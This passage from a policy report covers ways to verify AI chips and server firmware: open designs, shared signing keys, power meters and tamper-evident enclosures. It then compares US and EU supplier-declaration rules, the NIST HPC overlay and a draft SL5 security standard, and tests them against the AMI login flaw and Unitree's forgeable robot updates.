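| Open designs | Outsiders can search the security circuits for back doors | Use in leading AI chips; a way to match a finished chip to its design |
| Shared signing keys | No party can change the firmware alone | Agreement on who signs and who reviews the code |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips, independent of the chips' own reports | Suitable taps; software that can tell whether the data fits the declared work |
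| Power meters and other sensors | An independent estimate of how much work the chips did | Good models of how much power each kind of work uses |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Opening a machine leaves traces | Enclosures designed for AI servers |

Open designs, such as Caliptra, already exist for small parts of a chip. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be a separate block, so that its design can be public while the rest of the AI chip stays secret. The secret part could still contain a trojan, so they propose a version that places the guarantee processor directly in the path of data entering and leaving the chip, where it does not have to depend on what happens inside. Modifying the network card might achieve this, possibly without the chip maker's help.

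With shared signing, a device could store several parties' public keys and accept an update only if it carries, say, three valid signatures out of five. NVIDIA could not then add a kill switch on its own, even under government pressure. The extra signatures add little protection if the other signers don't read the code. Requiring everyone to sign would let any one party block an update, including an urgent security fix.

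Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, require the least trust in the chip maker. For example, 1,000 GPUs drawing 700 watts each use 16,800 kilowatt-hours in a day. If the owner's declared work accounts for only 12,000, inspectors can ask about the rest. To check the declarations, they could repeat part of the work on a separate group of computers that both sides trust. Both sides would first have to establish that they can trust the hardware in that group, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

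The sensors also need checking, because a network tap that one side supplies could spy on the other. Baker and colleagues suggest using devices that both sides have vetted. A monitoring device can be far simpler than a GPU, so its designers might use an older manufacturing process, like those on which Puschner and colleagues found every change. One side could also supply many identical devices and let the other choose some at random to destroy and examine, though a sample can miss altered devices.

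Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies involved, and that a determined state could probably get around the hardware checks until research made substantial progress. Interviews with staff, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work need much less preparation than these checks. They might also expose a dishonest chip maker, since several engineers would probably have to know about a deliberate back door. But nobody knows how well these methods would work against a small, loyal group.

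Good estimates of cost are also lacking. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate an extra 1–2% on the cost of a data centre in normal circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political support. These figures don't estimate what the hardware would cost.

They estimate that a chip maker might need one to four years to add the new hardware to its designs, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if a maker had started in April 2025, when they published the proposal, the process would not be complete before about the end of 2028. Fitting extra devices to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find the devices easier to disconnect.

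For checking what a chip has done in the past, an enclosure that shows visible traces of being opened is enough. To guarantee what the chip will do in future, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable it permanently when someone breaks in. That is a kill switch, although a public one that responds to tampering rather than to a command from the maker. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any check that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. A government that refused the H20 for fear of a remote shutdown would need to be very sure of that arrangement before accepting such an enclosure.

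## What laws and standards require suppliers to declare

A buyer who can't open the chips or read the source code can still ask the supplier to sign a declaration. Declarations are easy to collect, and a false one gives prosecutors a named person to pursue. A declaration's value depends on who signs it, what it covers, what evidence the signer needs, who checks it, and what happens if it is false. The table lists these details for two US requirements and one EU law as they stand in December 2026.

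| | US secure-software form | US connected-vehicle rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Optional for each agency since January 2026 | Yes for software, from model year 2027; for hardware, from model year 2030 | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Who signs | The software company's chief executive or an authorised employee | An officer or authorised employee of the carmaker or importer | The manufacturer |
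| About what | How the company develops software | That no company under Chinese or Russian control made or supplied certain parts | That the product meets the Act's security requirements |
| Evidence | None attached, but an agency can ask for some | Records of due diligence, available for ten years | A technical file, including a risk assessment and an SBOM |
| Who checks | The agency, if it chooses | The Commerce Department, if it chooses | National authorities; outside assessors for some products |
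| If it is false | Prosecution for lying to the government | The same, plus fines and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover; removal from the market |

None of the three requires attestation by the device.

### The US secure-software form

In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had hidden a back door in genuine, signed updates to SolarWinds network management software, which many US agencies used. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* explains that the Secure Software Development Attestation Form was meant to give the government one standard way to vet its software suppliers after that attack. A 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office required agencies to get a signed declaration from a software producer before using its product. The memorandum counted firmware as software, so it applied to BMC images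 too.

The signer declared that the company built its software in a secure environment, kept track of where its code came from and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. These statements describe the company's practices, so they could all be true even if the software it shipped had a serious flaw.

The budget office ended the requirement on 23 January 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), also known as M-26-05, rescinded the 2022 memorandum and a companion from 2023. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own policies for checking both. They may keep using the form, and they may write contracts that require an SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the agency should use the contract to request an SBOM of the running system. A supplier now has to sign the form only if an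 agency asks.

Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from one approach for everyone. A company that sells to several agencies may now have to satisfy a different policy for each.

### Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the connected-vehicle rule to keep Chinese and Russian technology out of the systems that connect cars to networks or drive them without a human. Compliance began on 17 March 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). A carmaker must file a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before it first imports or sells each model year with software for these systems.

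The rule, in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), requires the signer to certify that no company owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of China or Russia designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the software. The signer also certifies that their own company has done due diligence and can produce its records if BIS asks. The declaration has to be accurate only to the signer's "best knowledge", but the rule treats wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

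BIS originally wanted companies to submit bills of materials with their declarations. Hogan Lovells' *US BIS final rule prohibits imports sales of connected vehicles and systems* reports that the final rule dropped this requirement and lets carmakers that document their due diligence rely on statements from their suppliers. A carmaker's declaration may rest on a supplier's declaration, which may rest on another supplier's. For an ordinary declaration, a company may choose to hire an outside assessor, who must then name the supplier of each relevant component and explain how they checked.

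The rule's definition of covered software also excludes firmware, which it describes as software that mainly controls a particular piece of hardware. The hardware declaration will cover parts such as cellular modems and Wi-Fi modules, but most importers do not need one until model year 2030. Until then, a modem's firmware could apparently come from a Chinese company without making the carmaker's software declaration false.

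A software update does not by itself require a new declaration, so BIS may not find out when a carmaker replaces much of the code in cars it has already sold. The carmaker must correct its declaration within 60 days only if it discovers an error that could mislead BIS about where the technology came from.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations* describes another route, an Approved Supplier Registry that BIS announced in June 2026. A supplier can apply by explaining how it prevents or limits the risks of a particular product. Once the product is listed, carmakers can use it even if the rule would otherwise prohibit it, but they must still file declarations. BIS can remove a supplier at any time on national security grounds. The registry lets BIS consider security measures as well as ownership, though its value depends on how many suppliers BIS approves.

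### Foreign-made robots in US law

Unitree's robots fall outside the connected-vehicle rule, which covers only vehicles made mainly for public streets, roads and highways. A comparable law, the American Security Drone Act, bars federal agencies from buying drones from companies tied to China, with some exceptions. Congress passed it in December 2023 as part of the annual defence bill. It applies to aircraft, so it does not cover humanoids or robot dogs.

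Members of Congress have also introduced bills to stop federal agencies from buying Chinese humanoids. These bills have no legal force unless enacted, and even then they would not stop a private laboratory from buying a G1. The drone law and these bills apply according to who makes the machine. They do not require the maker to show that it signs its updates or that its cloud service checks who owns a robot.

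### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to another device or a network. Servers, BMC firmware and robots appear to qualify. The Act also covers a maker's cloud service if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, which would include much of what Unitree runs on its servers.

So far only the Act's reporting duties apply. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also tell affected users. *Get Ready* (Werry,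 Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily before.

The reporting duty applies to old products as well as new ones, but manufacturers don't have to report a flaw that a researcher finds unless someone has used it in an attack.

McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that most of the other obligations take effect on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect programs and settings from unauthorised changes, and distribute updates securely. They will have to fix flaws without delay during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They will also have to draw up an SBOM, but it need only list top-level components and they don't have to publish it.

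The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. For most products, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* notes that some products important for cybersecurity may need an outside assessment before sale. The Act's list of important products includes boot managers, network interfaces and processors with security functions, but manufacturers can still assess these products themselves if they follow approved standards. A robot such as the G1 probably counts as an ordinary product.

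National authorities in Europe can ask for the technical file, test the product and order it off the market without proving that the signer lied. Under the US false-statement law, prosecutors must show that the signer knew the statement was false, so an honest signer with poor evidence faces little legal risk under it. The European declaration is therefore a stronger promise on paper, but nobody will know how often the authorities test products until after December 2027.

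### Two standards for the organisations that run the machines

Technical standards mostly put duties on operators, who must then get what they need from suppliers. NIST, the US standards agency, published *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234) on 4 May 2026. It adapts NIST's general catalogue of security measures to supercomputers and the large clusters that train AI models, and adds guidance to 60 of those measures. Organisations outside government can adopt it voluntarily.

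NIST's overlay for high-performance computing seems to add little on suppliers. The public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), gives no extra guidance on the 12 supply chain measures. Operators must still carry out these measures, which include reviewing suppliers, inspecting for tampering and checking for counterfeit parts, but the draft does not explain how to do so for a cluster with thousands of GPUs. It tells operators to protect the integrity of system firmware but does not require attestation for this. Like the draft, the final version adds guidance to 60 measures, which suggests, but does not prove, that NIST changed little on suppliers.

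Guo and colleagues say in the draft that scanning one machine in a cluster for vulnerabilities may be enough, because a cluster contains many identical machines. That makes sense for a flaw in an official release, which every machine running that release will share. But the advice could mislead an operator who is worried about tampering, because it would miss an implant in one machine out of a thousand.

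*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes much further. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly stop the most important operations of the world's most capable state hackers. The standard describes a hypothetical attack with the resources of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, dated March 2026 and released more widely in May, and no law requires anyone to follow it.

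SL5 is the only one of the five requirements that explicitly calls for attestation. Before receiving sensitive data, AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) that hold a protected model must prove their identity and firmware to a remote party without relying on the server around them. They must also check one another before exchanging data. The operator has to keep verifying them while they run and store the results in a log that reveals tampering.

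Before accepting a delivery, the operator tests a sample of the accelerators. The tests should confirm that:

- the server cannot read the accelerator's protected memory;
- the accelerator's attestation reports are valid;
- the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.

Thiergart and colleagues do not give a sample size. A few units should be enough to show that the design lacks a security feature, but a sample can miss units altered in transit, and an altered chip could still pass all three tests. The draft therefore also calls for physical inspection with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, which have the same limits as any search for a hardware trojan. The draft accepts firmware based on the manufacturer's signature, so a dishonest manufacturer could also pass.

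The draft also reaches further down the supply chain than the other requirements do. The main supplier's contracts with its subcontractors must contain the same security terms, and the operator must look into "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". A third party is a direct supplier, and a fourth party is that company's supplier. For a typical BMC, the server brand would be the third party, the board maker the fourth and a firmware house such as AMI the fifth, with the designer of the BMC chip one step beyond. The draft refers readers to existing NIST guidance for most of this work, so it gives more detail on which suppliers to check than on how to check them.

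Some of its measures work even when a supplier is dishonest or careless. Encrypted links between sites must pass through two devices from different manufacturers, so a back door in one is not enough to read the traffic. A physical limit on outgoing data protects against theft of the model. If the limit were one megabit per second, copying out a 140-gigabyte model would take about 13 days, whatever firmware the attacker controlled. The limit does not stop an attacker from changing the model in place.

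Operators cannot yet buy everything on the list. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation in the B300, depend on the server's main processor for some of their memory protection, and that commercial products do not claim to resist physical attack. Chip makers need years to add such features, so the draft urges AI companies to ask for them while a chip is still being designed. The draft also relies partly on self-declaration, since a company's own security chief would certify its buildings. Whether this gives meaningful assurance is listed as an open question.

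### Would compliance have helped?

AMI's 2025 login flaw and Unitree's forgeable updates are a useful test of these requirements because the first was a coding mistake and the second a design weakness. The table assumes that each requirement was in force at the time and that the companies complied with it.

| Requirement | AMI's login flaw | Unitree's update key |
|---|---|---|
| US secure-software form | Documented the supplier's practices | Documented the supplier's practices |
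| Declaration of origin, as for cars | No effect, since AMI is American | Kept the robot out without revealing the flaw |
| EU reporting duties | Revealed the attacks, but not the flaw | No effect unless someone attacked a robot |
| EU product rules | Did not prevent the flaw, but probably sped up the fixes | Prevented it |
| NIST overlay | Made the BMC harder to reach | Not designed for robots |
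| SL5 draft | Made the BMC harder to reach and limited the damage | Revealed it, if someone applied the same tests to a robot |

No declaration would have prevented the AMI flaw, because AMI appears not to have known about it and could have signed in good faith that MegaRAC required a password. The EU rules would have helped afterwards. Each server brand would have had to warn the authorities within a day of learning that attackers were using the flaw in its products, and fix it without delay. A brand also could not have kept selling old stock with a flaw it knew about. A complete SBOM might have spared NetApp some of the weeks it spent working out which of its products were affected.

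The two standards would have helped by keeping attackers away from the BMC. The NIST draft restricts a cluster's management network to administrators, and SL5 cuts the whole system off from outside networks. Attestation would not have helped before the fix, because the flawed firmware was the approved release. Afterwards, it could have shown which servers still needed the update.

Regulation had a better chance of catching Unitree's flaw. An update format that lets anyone forge an update is hard to reconcile with a duty to distribute updates securely. The EU technical file must describe how the manufacturer meets that duty, so an official reading it could have noticed the problem. But if Unitree had assessed itself, confused encryption with a signature, and declared the robot compliant, the flaw would have remained until someone else checked. The SL5 test is more reliable here because the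 buyer gives the device an unsigned file and watches what it does.

Such a simple test has limits too. Supermicro's boards would probably have passed it, even though Binarly could get altered firmware past their checks.

### Arguments over mandates

Vought's memorandum is the best-known case against compulsory declarations. He argues that the federal form "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and neglected insecure hardware. The complaint about compliance is plausible, because a company can satisfy a form about its practices with lawyers and policy documents while its engineers change nothing. But the memorandum contains no figures on cost or security, and it would be hard to count the attacks that the form prevented. The complaint about hardware is fair, but the new policy doesn't set hardware requirements for suppliers either and only refers agencies to CISA's guidance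 on hardware lists.

Dropping a common form may also create paperwork, a point Crowell & Moring make in their title. This is the most practical reply to Vought. If agencies still want assurances, a supplier would rather answer the same questions once. A shared form fails when its questions are poor, which is a reason to improve the questions.

Small suppliers have a stronger complaint. A firm with 20 employees that makes one sensor cannot spread the cost of lawyers and assessors over billions of dollars in sales, as a large server maker can. Contract terms passed down through every tier eventually reach such firms, and some of them may stop selling to regulated customers, which would leave buyers with fewer suppliers. The CTA, an American technology trade group, raised a related objection to the proposed connected-vehicle rule. It argued that about one year for software and four for hardware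 might not give companies enough time to vet their supply chains and find alternatives.

Regulators have responded more with exemptions than with delays. BIS kept the model years the CTA had objected to, but it exempted older software that no Chinese or Russian company has since maintained. The EU does not fine small firms for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, although small firms can also be attacked. These concessions reduce the burden on suppliers, but each leaves some code that nobody has to check.

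A declaration that a part isn't Chinese is not evidence about its security. A rule based on country of origin would have allowed the American Vision 60, despite its faults. Such a rule can make buyers less careful if they treat an approved country of origin as a sign of quality. China's charge against NVIDIA's H20 also rested on origin rather than on evidence about the chip.

Defenders of these rules reply that passing an inspection today is weak evidence of what a supplier's next update will contain. They argue that the risk depends on who could order the supplier to add a back door, and that ownership and jurisdiction are evidence of that. This is a good argument about deliberate sabotage by a government, but it doesn't apply to honest mistakes. A country that relies on declarations of origin still needs another way to find them.
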